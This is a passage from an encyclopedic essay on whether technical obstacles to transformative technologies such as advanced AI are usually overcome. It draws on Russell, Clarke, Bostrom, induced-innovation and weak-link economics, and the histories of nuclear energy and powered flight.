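# Whether technical obstacles to transformative technology are usually overcome

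## The claim that obstacles to technology are usually got round

Forecasters predicting when a new technology will arrive have to decide how much weight to give the obstacles in its way. An obstacle is anything that prevents a technology from reaching a stated level of performance, cost or use by the known route. A workaround reaches the goal without removing the obstacle, for example by using another method or material, or by changing the design. Some forecasters think people find workarounds so regularly that a technical obstacle rarely stops an important technology for long. Others reply that the famous examples are the successes, and that some obstacles last for decades or are never overcome. The dispute matters most for transformative technologies, which would change a whole society as steam power and electricity did, because governments and firms may need to prepare for them years ahead.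 Much of the recent argument is about advanced AI.

Optimists hold that bottlenecks are common but lasting binding constraints are rare. A bottleneck is the scarcest input or slowest step in a process, and it sets the pace of the whole process while it lasts. A binding constraint is a limit that holds back the result no matter how much the other inputs grow.

### The argument and its best-known recent use

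In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

1. The goal is possible: nothing in physical law rules it out.
2. An obstacle blocks a route, and an important goal usually has several routes to it, some of them unknown at the time of the forecast.
3. An important goal keeps attracting money and talent. When one route closes, effort moves to the others, all the more so where scarcity has raised the reward for a substitute (economists call this induced innovation).
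4. Experts have a poor record of telling which obstacles will last, and have often declared impossible what somebody else soon did.

On this view, a forecaster who knows only that an important technology faces a serious obstacle should still expect the technology to arrive without long delay, and nobody should make a plan that depends on the obstacle remaining.

That conclusion contains both a forecast and practical advice, and the advice can be sound even if the forecast is wrong. Suppose an obstacle has a 90% chance of holding. Predicting a workaround would probably be a mistake, but a planner who stands to lose everything if one is found would still be foolish not to prepare.

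Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the claim mainly as advice. "Betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy, particularly when our future is at stake," he wrote in *Human Compatible*, as quoted on Human Journey's page about the book. His example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of atomic power a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In the slides for a talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell stated the underlying premise that success in AI is "limited only by ingenuity and physics".

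Russell named the people he was answering in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article based on the book. Only some of them had made a claim about obstacles. AI100, a long-running Stanford study of the field, had denied in a report that a race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell replied that the report gave no evidence for this, and asked what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worry about superintelligent AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell answered that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people but have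 gained little from it. Others on his list, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, had instead disputed the danger of such machines.

In his reply to Ng, Russell does not try to show that the technology is near. He imagines astronomers finding an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 2069, and asks whether anyone would wait until 2068 to start work. The right time to begin depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on the date of the event. This is a good argument for early preparation, and it would still be good if no obstacle to advanced AI were overcome for forty years. *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex (2020), similarly observed that for the book as a whole Russell needs only the weak proposition that AI systems will at some point become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing. His argument does not support the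 stronger claim that obstacles are overcome quickly.

### Two ways of being wrong about an obstacle

The premise about experts owes much to Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer and early advocate of space flight. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke sorted mistaken predictions of impossibility into two classes. A "failure of nerve" occurs when the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept where they lead. A "failure of imagination" occurs when the forecaster has weighed the known facts correctly but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

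Clarke's best example of a failure of nerve is a 1926 calculation by Professor A. W. Bickerton. A projectile must travel at seven miles a second to escape the Earth's gravity. At that speed, a gram has energy equivalent to 15,180 calories, whereas a gram of nitroglycerine, which Bickerton took as the most violent explosive available, yields less than 1,500. Bickerton concluded that the explosive could not lift even itself off the planet and that the scheme was basically impossible. His figures were correct, but he wrongly assumed that the fuel has to escape too. The fuel can burn close to the ground if it passes its energy to the payload, so each pound of payload simply needs at least ten pounds of explosive. Kerosene with liquid oxygen also holds more energy by weight than nitroglycerine. Fifteen years later, the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a return trip to the Moon would take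 a million tons at take-off for every pound of payload. Clarke put the true figure at about one ton. Campbell had assumed a wasteful path and such gentle acceleration that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity at low altitude.

In both cases the obstacle belonged to one design, and a careful reader could have learned this from work already in print. Failures of imagination can't be caught this way. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. He was proved wrong by the spectroscope, which made it possible to determine their composition from their light. Clarke did not blame Comte, since nobody could have imagined the instrument. He concluded that such breakthroughs have bypassed so many "insuperable obstacles" that no picture of the future can ignore breakthroughs, though he conceded that nobody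 can foresee them.

The concession weakens the lesson for a forecaster. Unforeseeable discoveries may remove any obstacle, but this does not help distinguish obstacles that will be overcome next year from those that will remain for two centuries. Clarke also chose his cases because the sceptics in them were wrong, and this selection bias means the cases cannot show how often sceptics are right.

Clarke wrote that anything theoretically possible will be achieved, whatever the technical difficulties, "if it is desired greatly enough". Unless someone measures the desire beforehand, by money or by years of work, no failure could count against this rule, because a defender can always answer that people did not want the project enough.

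### Possible, eventual and timely

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a related idea more carefully in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His Technological Completion Conjecture is that, unless people more or less give up on science and technology, they will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

Bostrom's conjecture is narrower than it looks. By "possible" he means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture covers capabilities, such as crossing an ocean in hours, rather than particular machines for achieving them. It is also limited to important and basic capabilities. Looser versions omit this qualification, such as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture*, which refers to "all possible technological capabilities". Obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use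 it, so the conjecture could be true even if an obstacle to widespread use lasted for ever.

Bostrom says the conjecture is not a tautology, because it could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that even an indefinitely long effort would not reach it. Or people might be able to develop some technology but never do so, even though research in general continued. He doubts the second because neglected goals get easier. Either someone finds an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The condition that effort continues therefore applies to science and technology as a whole, and is still met if one field loses its funding for a generation.

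People often run together three claims: that a goal is possible, that people will eventually reach it, and that they will reach it in time to matter to a given forecast. Bostrom's conjecture assumes the first and supports only the second, on condition that effort continues. He leaves open the order in which technologies arrive and the dates. Suppose a breakthrough is certain to come eventually and has the same 1 per cent chance of coming in every year. The chance that it comes within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, a little under 10 per cent, and the wait has even odds of exceeding about 69 years. With an annual chance of 10 per cent, the ten-year figure is 65 per cent. The conjecture fits both cases equally well, though nobody would plan for them in the same way.

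The clearest example comes from Clarke's own material. By Clarke's account, the mathematician Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing machines by 1819, and spent £17,000 of public money and much of his own trying to build one. The precision engineering he needed for the cogs did not exist. Computers working on his principles arrived in the 1940s, using electronics. Babbage was right that such machines were possible, but they came more than a century later, too late to benefit the government that had funded him. Clarke himself later moved from claiming that something would happen to claiming when. In a talk of about 1970, he said of contact with extraterrestrials and of ultra-intelligent machines, "They're both going to happen, but nobody knows when." A few sentences later, he said the machines would probably arrive by 2001.

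The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a sceptic, argued in *The Myth of AI*, an essay for the website Edge (2014), that rapid acceleration does not show that a goal is near unless one knows the distance. He added that reality can be "impressive in the obstacles and the challenges it puts up". His argument supports uncertainty about the distance, which includes the chance that the goal is close. Russell's view on timing is closer to Lanier's than their conclusions suggest. In a later essay, he likewise called the breakthroughs that would lead to general-purpose AI "much harder to predict" than the field's progress over the next decade.

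### Five things that can happen to an obstacle

To say that people "got round" an obstacle can describe several quite different histories. An obstacle can meet five fates:

1. People remove it. Early critics of the motor car objected that there were no roads outside the cities, and within a lifetime, as Clarke noted, builders had covered much of the United States with them.
2. People bypass it. Astronomers learned what stars consist of from starlight, without going to fetch a sample.
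3. People push it back at rising cost. Soviet engineers who had to carry a five-ton atomic bomb between continents built a rocket of about 200 tons, when the German V-2 had weighed 14.
4. A change of goal makes it irrelevant. American planners largely set long-range rockets aside until, by Clarke's account, thermonuclear warheads five times lighter removed the need to lift five tons.
5. It holds. Babbage died in 1871 without his machine.

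The Soviet and American histories began with the same obstacle, so its nature alone did not determine the outcome. Money and patience also mattered. Babbage's case shows that the label depends on when the obstacle is assessed. An observer would have labelled his obstacle "holds" in 1871 and "bypassed" in 1950.

These outcomes also differ in how well they support the optimist's claim. Removal and bypass are clear successes. Rising cost is a success only while someone keeps paying, and it can gradually become a binding constraint without progress stopping on any particular day. A changed goal is a doubtful success, because it may satisfy the people who wanted the technology even though the original forecast, read strictly, has failed.

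### When solutions lag behind the need

The argument's third premise, that effort shifts to another route, assumes that ingenuity will be available when people need it. Thomas Homer-Dixon (1995) questioned this assumption in *The Ingenuity Gap*. Homer-Dixon, a political scientist then at the University of Toronto, was writing about poor countries short of cropland, water and forests, but his framework is general. He defines ingenuity as ideas applied to practical social and technical problems. A society's requirement for ingenuity is the least it needs to stay as well off as before despite a scarcity. Its supply is the amount its institutions actually deliver, which involves both thinking of solutions and putting them into practice. An ingenuity gap opens when supply falls short of the requirement.

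Homer-Dixon agrees with the optimists that scarcity raises prices and that higher prices reward inventors, but he argues that scarcity can also reduce the supply of ideas while increasing the need for them. Many optimists assume that this supply is almost unlimited at no higher price, whereas four things can restrict it. First, markets may fail to price a scarce resource properly, or inventors may be unable to capture the benefit of their ideas. Second, small groups with an interest in the existing order may block reforms, and scarcity tends to provoke them. Third, capital may run short, including human capital. In 1980 sub-Saharan Africa had about 45 research scientists and engineers per million people, against 2,900 in developed countries. Fourth, science itself has limits. Research grows more expensive as it advances, some systems may be too complex for anyone to understand, and social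 turmoil can wreck a research establishment. Discoveries are also hard to speed up because each builds on earlier ones, and a finished discovery may take decades to spread.

In a talk recorded by the Carnegie Endowment (2000), Homer-Dixon used the gap to explain why some societies adapt to scarcity fairly easily while others in similar conditions suffer instability and violence. It is less clear how far the idea applies to a well-funded industry. Such an industry has capital and a dense network of experts, so his point about poverty applies much less. Money helps less where science has to build on earlier work, and it does little to shorten the time that delivery takes.

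Homer-Dixon's concept has a weakness that mirrors Clarke's. He admits that he has no precise measure of ingenuity and calls the argument heuristic. Without a measure, an analyst can detect a gap only by noticing that a problem has persisted, and calling that a gap doesn't explain it. Still, his challenge to the optimist needs only the modest premise that "infinite ingenuity is never available". If the supply is finite and slow, a good solution to an obstacle may come too late.

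### What "usually" and "for long" would have to mean

The claim that obstacles are usually overcome eventually is almost impossible to test, because a capability nobody has yet obtained may still come. The claim that they are usually overcome in a timely way can be tested once someone defines its two vague words.

The claim that obstacles are "usually" got round is about a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in a defined set of comparable cases. The set has to include obstacles that were not overcome, and an investigator has to choose the cases without looking at the outcomes. A suitable set might contain every obstacle that competent people said in print, at the time, stood between a funded effort and a physically possible goal. The investigator also has to judge the goal's importance by what people thought then, because in hindsight the technologies that arrived will look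 important and the ones that didn't will have been forgotten. "Usually" ordinarily means more than half the time, but Russell's argument implies that a planner facing a catastrophe might act even if only a tenth of such obstacles had been overcome.

The investigator must define "for long" as a number of years, chosen to suit the decision at hand. A fifteen-year delay is trivial to a historian of the steam engine but decisive for a company that must repay its loans in five. The investigator should also fix in advance what level of performance, cost or use counts as success, and say whether a changed goal counts too. An obstacle that has stood for only three years cannot yet count as having held for ten, but dropping it from the sample would bias the result towards obstacles that were overcome quickly.

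## Theory: when a blocked path stops a technology and when it does not

Optimists assume that an important goal usually has several routes to it, so a single blocked route matters little. But many goals also have several requirements, and a project fails if it misses any one of them. Two people may therefore disagree about whether an obstacle is fatal, even though both reason correctly, because one thinks it blocks only one of several routes and the other thinks it blocks a requirement.

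### Alternative routes and joint requirements

Suppose engineers can reach a goal by any of five independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working whether or not the others do. The project fails only if all five routes fail, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of success is about 83%. A specialist in any one route would be right to bet against that route but wrong to conclude that the goal was out of reach. Bickerton and Campbell, the sceptics of space flight in Clarke's book, made this sort of mistake when each judged the whole enterprise by one design.

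Suppose instead that the goal has five requirements, and that engineers have an independent 80% chance of meeting each. Their chance of meeting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The project will probably fail, even though each specialist has good reason to be confident about their own requirement.

Both calculations depend heavily on the routes being independent. Suppose all five routes need the same prerequisite, such as a new material, which has a 50% chance of being found. If it is found, each route has an independent 60% chance of working. Each route still has a 30% chance overall (0.5 × 0.6), but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or 49%. Increasing the number of routes to ten could raise this to no more than 50%, whereas ten independent routes would give a 97% chance of success. A long list of alternatives is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked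 what they have in common.

Dependence among requirements usually raises the chance of meeting all of them. Suppose a project has five requirements and is equally likely to get a strong team, which meets each one with probability 95%, or a weak team, which meets each one with probability 65%. The average chance of meeting each requirement is 80%. If the requirements were independent, the chance of meeting all five would be 33%, but because they depend on the same team, it is 44%. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities as though they were independent will be too pessimistic when success at one step makes success at the next more likely.

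Most real projects mix the two patterns, because engineers can meet some of the requirements in more than one way. If each of the five requirements has a second, independent method that also has an 80% chance of working, the probability of meeting any one requirement rises to 96%, and the probability of meeting all five is 82%. If only four have a backup, the probability of meeting all five drops to 68%, and the requirement without a backup accounts for most of the remaining risk. Looking for the requirement with the fewest alternatives is more useful than counting obstacles.

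*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) lists fallbacks that fit the first pattern well. Bostrom expected the silicon technology of the day to reach its physical limit in about 2007, but did not think this would stop computers from getting faster. Manufacturers print circuits on silicon with light, and phase-shift masks, which sharpen the projected pattern, might narrow the lines to 0.13 micrometres. After that, manufacturers could turn to extreme ultraviolet light or x-rays. If those failed, they could write circuits with an electron beam, which is slow and expensive, or use the beam only for the few parts of a chip where speed mattered most. They could also stack more layers on a chip, make bigger wafers, switch to a material such as gallium arsenide, or connect many moderately fast processors.

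This list is long partly because Bostrom defined the goal broadly, and a broader goal can be reached in more ways. Gordon Moore's original observation was about how many components fit on a chip, which using many processors in parallel does not increase. Bostrom proposed restating Moore's law as exponential growth in computing power per dollar, and under that definition parallel machines count. But they help only with jobs that can be divided among processors, and Bostrom relied on them because he thought brain-like computation was such a job.

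His routes were also not independent, because all of them needed money. Bostrom noted that a modern chip factory might cost over $2 billion, that the industry was spending $20 billion to $30 billion a year on research and development, and that progress could slow if funding levelled out, "as it sooner or later will". Funding was thus a shared prerequisite of the kind that reduced 83% to 49%. His paper also contains a case of joint requirements. He wrote that to build a superintelligence by imitating the brain, researchers would need powerful enough hardware, the right learning rules, an adequate initial architecture and a rich flow of sensory input. He thought sensory input would be easy to supply and architecture was a more serious problem. Having many routes to fast hardware would not have helped with the architecture.

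### How scarcity directs invention

The probabilities so far have stayed fixed throughout the project. Economists have argued since the 1930s that scarcity changes these probabilities by influencing what inventors choose to work on. John Hicks wrote in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that economises on whatever has become expensive. The theory of induced innovation began with this idea.

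Suppose a firm spends $100 a day, including $5 on energy. A device that halves its energy use would save it $2.50 a day, or 2.5% of its costs. If the price of energy quadruples and the firm cannot cut its use with its existing equipment, its energy bill rises to $20 and its total costs to $115. The same device would then save it $10 a day, or 8.7% of its costs. The higher price makes the device four times as valuable, so more people will try to invent it, even though they are no better at inventing than before.

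In the 1960s Charles Kennedy and others turned Hicks's idea into a formal model, which Daron Acemoglu later reviewed and rebuilt in *Factor Prices and Technical Change* (2001). Firms in the model choose how far to raise the productivity of labour and how far to raise that of capital, and faster progress on one means slower progress on the other. Each firm picks the mix that cuts its costs fastest. A 1% gain in the productivity of labour is worth more when wages are a larger part of costs, so research moves towards the expensive input, as Hicks had supposed.

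Acemoglu explains that this model was weak because its firms minimised current costs instead of maximising profit over time. With profit-maximising firms the model had no solution, because a firm that could expand its inputs and its technology together would face increasing returns and no limit on its size. The model also had no inventors who sold technology. Acemoglu added monopolists who invent machines and rent them to producers. In his model, a price effect draws research towards scarce inputs, because goods made with them sell for more. There is also a market size effect, which draws research towards abundant inputs because the machines that use them have more buyers.

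*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) showed that whether the price effect or the market-size effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is below one, a shortage raises the price of the scarce input so much that inventors concentrate on making better use of it. If it is above one, they improve the abundant input because its market is larger. The market therefore directs research at a bottleneck most strongly when the bottleneck is serious, which supports the optimist's case.

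Scarcity does not necessarily make technology as a whole advance faster. The historian H. J. Habakkuk claimed in 1962 that expensive labour pushed nineteenth-century America to mechanise ahead of Britain, and many writers have generalised from his case. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, found that labour scarcity encourages technological advances if the new technology reduces the value of an extra worker, as a machine that replaces spinners does. If the technology instead makes an extra worker more valuable, scarcity discourages it, because there are fewer workers to use it and less profit to pay for it. Most standard models of economic growth assume technology of the second kind, so in them a labour shortage slows progress.

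Acemoglu's paper also shows that a shortage doesn't always lead to better technology. Suppose that firms compete freely and have already adopted whichever available technology yields the most net output. If labour then becomes slightly scarcer and they change their methods, the change only limits the damage. It isn't an advance, because the new method was no better than the old one at the previous level of labour supply. Scarcity can leave an economy with better technology than it would otherwise have had only if something was already keeping firms from the best choice, such as an inventor's monopoly or benefits that leak to competitors. Workarounds that only limit the damage still overcome an obstacle, but some of the loss remains.

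All these models take the frontier as given. They describe how inventors divide their effort, assuming that effort produces results, so a forecaster cannot use them to predict whether a search will succeed. In *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, an essay on innovation in three crises, Matt Clancy argues that invention depends on knowledge as well as necessity. He points out that if need were enough, mRNA vaccines would have arrived sooner. The successful Covid-19 vaccines drew on decades of earlier research, and people in a crisis generally have to rely on existing knowledge.

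Missing knowledge is another form of the shared prerequisite in the earlier arithmetic. Tripling a research budget might raise a 1% annual chance of success to nearly 3%. But if every route depends on a discovery that nobody has made, this year's chance is zero, and it stays zero with triple the budget unless some of the money goes to the underlying science. Even then, the reward that scarcity creates for a solution may not reach the scientists who could help, because nobody yet knows which field the discovery will come from.

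### When a scarce input limits output

Probabilities of success suit a goal that people either reach or miss. Much of technological progress is a matter of degree, however, and there the question is how far growth in one input can make up for a shortage of another. Economists often answer it with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, K and L are the quantities of any two inputs, traditionally capital and labour, and ρ determines how well one replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity of 0.5 means that if L becomes 1% more expensive relative to K, producers reduce the amount of L they use relative to K by about 0.5%.

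One unit of each input gives one unit of output. Suppose L stays at 1 and K rises to 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(½/K + ½/L), so output is 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98. No increase in K can fully double output, because ½/K approaches zero but ½/L stays at ½. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and output is (½ × 10 + ½ × 1)², or 30.25, and it rises without limit as K grows.

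| Elasticity | Output when K = 10 | Output when K = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none |

L is a binding constraint, in the strict sense, whenever the elasticity is below one, but the height of the ceiling it imposes depends on the elasticity. The ceiling equals L multiplied by 2^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity, and it rises steeply as σ approaches one. In the row for 0.9, growth must eventually stop, but only at 512 times the starting level, which may be beyond anything the forecast covers. At 0.3 the ceiling is so low that further growth in K adds almost nothing once K reaches 10.

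The same formula shows which inventions pay best, and it illustrates Acemoglu's price effect, which favors improving the scarce input, and his market size effect, which favors improving the abundant one. In a competitive market at an elasticity of 0.5, with K at 100, the owners of L collect 99% of all income. An invention that lets one unit of L do the work of two would raise the ceiling from 2 to 4, while one that doubled the power of K would be nearly worthless. At an elasticity of 2, the owners of K collect 91% of income, and inventors gain more by improving K.

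### Amdahl's law and weak links

Computer designers know the low ceiling as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer architect who argued in 1967 that the parts of a program that must run in sequence limit the gain from adding processors. If a fraction p of the running time can go s times faster and the rest cannot change, the whole program speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). When p is 90%, making that part a hundred times faster makes the program 9.2 times faster, and the limit is 10 however fast that part becomes. When p is one half, the same hundredfold improvement yields 1.98, as before, because Amdahl's formula is then the production function above with an elasticity of 0.5. The formula applies whenever the times or costs of necessary steps add up and nobody can trade one step for another.

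*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why progress may come in spurts, using the example of software with two necessary processes. Their computing requirements add, so overall efficiency A follows 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. When the two processes are equally efficient, a 1% improvement in the second raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once the second is a hundred times as efficient as the first, another 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by only about 0.01%. Somebody watching the early stage would see fast progress and might well extrapolate it, even though improving the second process alone can at most double overall efficiency from the point where the two were equal.

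Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, objected in 1988 that users who get a bigger machine generally take on a bigger problem, and that processors can often share most of the extra work. The sequential part then takes up a smaller fraction of the total. This doesn't help anyone who needs the original program to run a thousand times faster.

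Economists use the term "weak links" for necessary tasks that limit the output of a whole economy or firm, as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain. Charles Jones of Stanford gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth cannot accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

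*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) formalizes this idea and credits it to Michael Kremer (1993) and to earlier work by Jones. In the model, output depends on many tasks, all essential, with an elasticity of substitution between them well below one. A firm with an infinite amount of every task except one would still have finite output, equal to the amount it can produce of the remaining task.

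Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They have no direct measurement of it, so they reason from the elasticity between capital and labour, which most studies put below one, with recent estimates between 0.3 and 0.7. That elasticity reflects both how poorly tasks substitute for each other and the option of giving a task to a machine, so the elasticity between tasks alone should be no higher. They also point out that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3.0% today, despite an enormous growth in computing power. An elasticity below one would produce this fall, because the abundant input's price drops so far that its share of income shrinks. But the share had risen from about 3.7% in the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper fast, and a fixed elasticity below one cannot explain that rise by itself. New uses for computers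 could explain it, and they would have changed the production process that the elasticity describes.

### How the elasticity itself can change

The worked example kept the elasticity constant while K grew a hundredfold. That is reasonable over a month, but over thirty years it assumes that nobody invents a substitute for L, which is the point in dispute. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, include this difference between the short and long run in a model of fossil energy. In their model, it is almost impossible to substitute other inputs for energy with existing technology, just as a car built to do thirty miles to the gallon still needs a gallon every thirty miles. Over longer periods, researchers can work on saving energy, so the economy can substitute far more easily than any existing machine can. If research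 did not respond, energy costs would eventually take up all of national income. When it does respond, Hassler and colleagues estimate that energy's share settles a little below 10%.

Jones and Tonetti's model has a similar feature, though the phrase "weak links" tends to obscure it. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, but within any single task a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes, and the firm uses whichever is cheaper. Threshing grain, for example, has passed from labourers to combine harvesters. Once a machine is good enough to do a task, that task stops being a limit. Jones and Tonetti therefore note that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour exceeds 0.3 when the set of automated tasks can change.

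In their equations, the gain from automation also depends heavily on how many tasks are left. Suppose that machines perform a fraction β of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and that workers, who are equally good at every task, all move to the remaining ones. Output per worker is then (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ)) times what it was with no machines. With σ at 0.5, automating half the tasks multiplies output by 4, automating 90% multiplies it by 100, and automating 99% by 10,000. At their preferred value of 0.3, the multiples are about 2.7, 27 and 720. Output remains finite as long as a single task needs a person, so pessimists are right that weak links limit it. But it can become very large before the last task is automated, which may be enough for the optimists' case. The multiples are so large partly because freed workers can move to the remaining tasks. The gain is much smaller where the scarce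 input cannot move between tasks, as with a particular mineral or a few specialists whose skills apply to only one task.

Extending machines to new tasks seems to have mattered more historically than improving them at old ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the productivity growth in American business from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with all the later improvements in their machines. The figure is rough because they dated the automation of tasks by querying ChatGPT. On this estimate, most growth came from getting round weak links, which people evidently did repeatedly, yet productivity rose by only about 1.2% a year over the period.

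*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Dominic Coey, 2026) traces much of the gap between the two camps' AI forecasts to how seriously each takes weak links. Part of the disagreement is about what a task is. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks that production will always need. Jones and Tonetti do assume this, but they define tasks broadly. Farmers have always had to till the soil, and by their definition the ox-drawn plough and the satellite-guided tractor are new procedures for that same task. This definition covers most ordinary workarounds, but it works less well when a redesign removes a task altogether, as when a bank that moves online no longer needs anyone to run a branch.

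Sceptics can reply, without assuming fixed tasks, that an elasticity measured over small changes may tell us little about large ones, because producers make the easy substitutions first. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a critique of a forecast in which AI multiplies the remote workforce a thousandfold, shows that when jobs differ even slightly more than the usual formula allows, an elasticity that starts high can fall arbitrarily quickly as one input grows. We could not predict this fall from experience with modest increases in remote work. The elasticity can rise over time as inventors find substitutes, but it can also fall as the imbalance between inputs grows and producers use up the substitutes they have. Which happens faster is an empirical question that the production function does not settle.

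Invention also has weak links. Jones and Tonetti model the production of ideas like the production of goods, with essential tasks that substitute poorly for one another. A shortage of experienced researchers, test facilities or time for long trials can therefore slow the search for a substitute, however much money scarcity has attracted to it. But in their model, ideas also help automate more tasks, including research tasks, which speeds up the supply of ideas. Because of the weak links, this acceleration is slow for a long time and becomes explosive only when machines take over the last of them.

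## Case histories of barriers that fell

People who argue that technical obstacles give way often cite three cases: nuclear energy, powered flight, and nitrogen fertiliser made from air. In each of the first two, a leading scientist said it could not be done, while in the third, a leading scientist warned that people would go hungry unless chemists succeeded. Popular accounts usually leave out the scientists' reasons. Forecasters need those reasons because an expert can be right that one method won't work but wrong that the goal is impossible.

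### Nuclear energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, described 25 years of work on turning one element into another in a talk to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. His remark about "moonshine" survives in several versions. According to Nature's report of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), he warned people who hoped to get power this way that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". In the Times version, quoted on the website Today in Science History, he also calls the energy from breaking up atoms "a very poor kind of thing". In a Calgary newspaper's version, reproduced on the quotation page *Ernest Rutherford*, he concedes that "Some day the knowledge we may gain may be of practical value". But in A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, he says that physicists could not control atomic energy to any commercial extent and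 were "not likely ever to be able to do so".

So it is unclear whether he dismissed atomic power altogether or only the method then in use. He was right about the method. At the same meeting, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described a machine that fired protons at 700 kilovolts into light elements such as lithium. A lithium nucleus that absorbs a proton splits and releases about 25 times the proton's energy, so one proton in 25 had to split a nucleus for the reactions to release as much energy as the beam carried. But nuclei are tiny, and their positive charge repels protons. Nearly all the protons lost their energy to electrons in the target, and far fewer than one in a million split a nucleus.

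Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in a newspaper. By his own account, he was crossing a London street when he thought of another route. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, carry no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If the nuclei of some element split on absorbing one neutron and gave off two, those two could split two more nuclei, and a large enough lump would sustain the reaction without a beam. After 80 doublings, the number of splitting nuclei would pass 10²⁴, about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

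The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates this idea to 12 September, the day after the speech. Szilard, recalling it more than twenty years later, placed it only around the time of the meeting, in "August or September or October". The famous interval of less than a day is therefore a plausible reconstruction.

Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but did not know which element could sustain one. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because physicists were using a wrong figure for the mass of helium. He wanted about £2,000 to have all 92 elements tested, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed. In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

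That same year Enrico Fermi split uranium in Rome without realising it. He thought he had made a new, heavier element, as Science News' *Here are the Top 10 times scientific imagination failed* recounts, and physicists ignored the chemist Ida Noddack when she suggested that the nucleus had broken apart. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the fragments in 1938, and Lise Meitner worked out what had happened. Fermi still called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10 per cent, according to If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. On 3 March 1939 Szilard showed in New York that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. The first reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after the speech, and the first full-scale commercial power station opened in England in 1956.

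Rutherford may have had other motives for the remark. According to Science News, some historians have suggested that he foresaw the release of nuclear energy and wanted to discourage people from attempting it. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes him as afraid that it would come before people had learned to live in peace. If he had such motives, the remark is poor evidence of what he expected.

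Taken at face value, Rutherford's remarks dismissing atomic power fit what Clarke called a failure of imagination, because nobody had yet discovered the vital fact that uranium splits. Szilard's alternative, a neutron chain reaction, also depended on that fact. If uranium had given off too few neutrons, no ingenuity could have produced a chain reaction in it. In September 1933 nobody could have known whether any suitable element existed, so a forecaster would have had no good grounds for confidence either way.

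### Powered flight

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected American astronomers of his day, gave a fuller argument than Rutherford's. He pointed out that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to support twice as much. Making the parts thinner would save weight but lose strength. He thought that carrying a man would require a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Without such a metal, he thought the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect.

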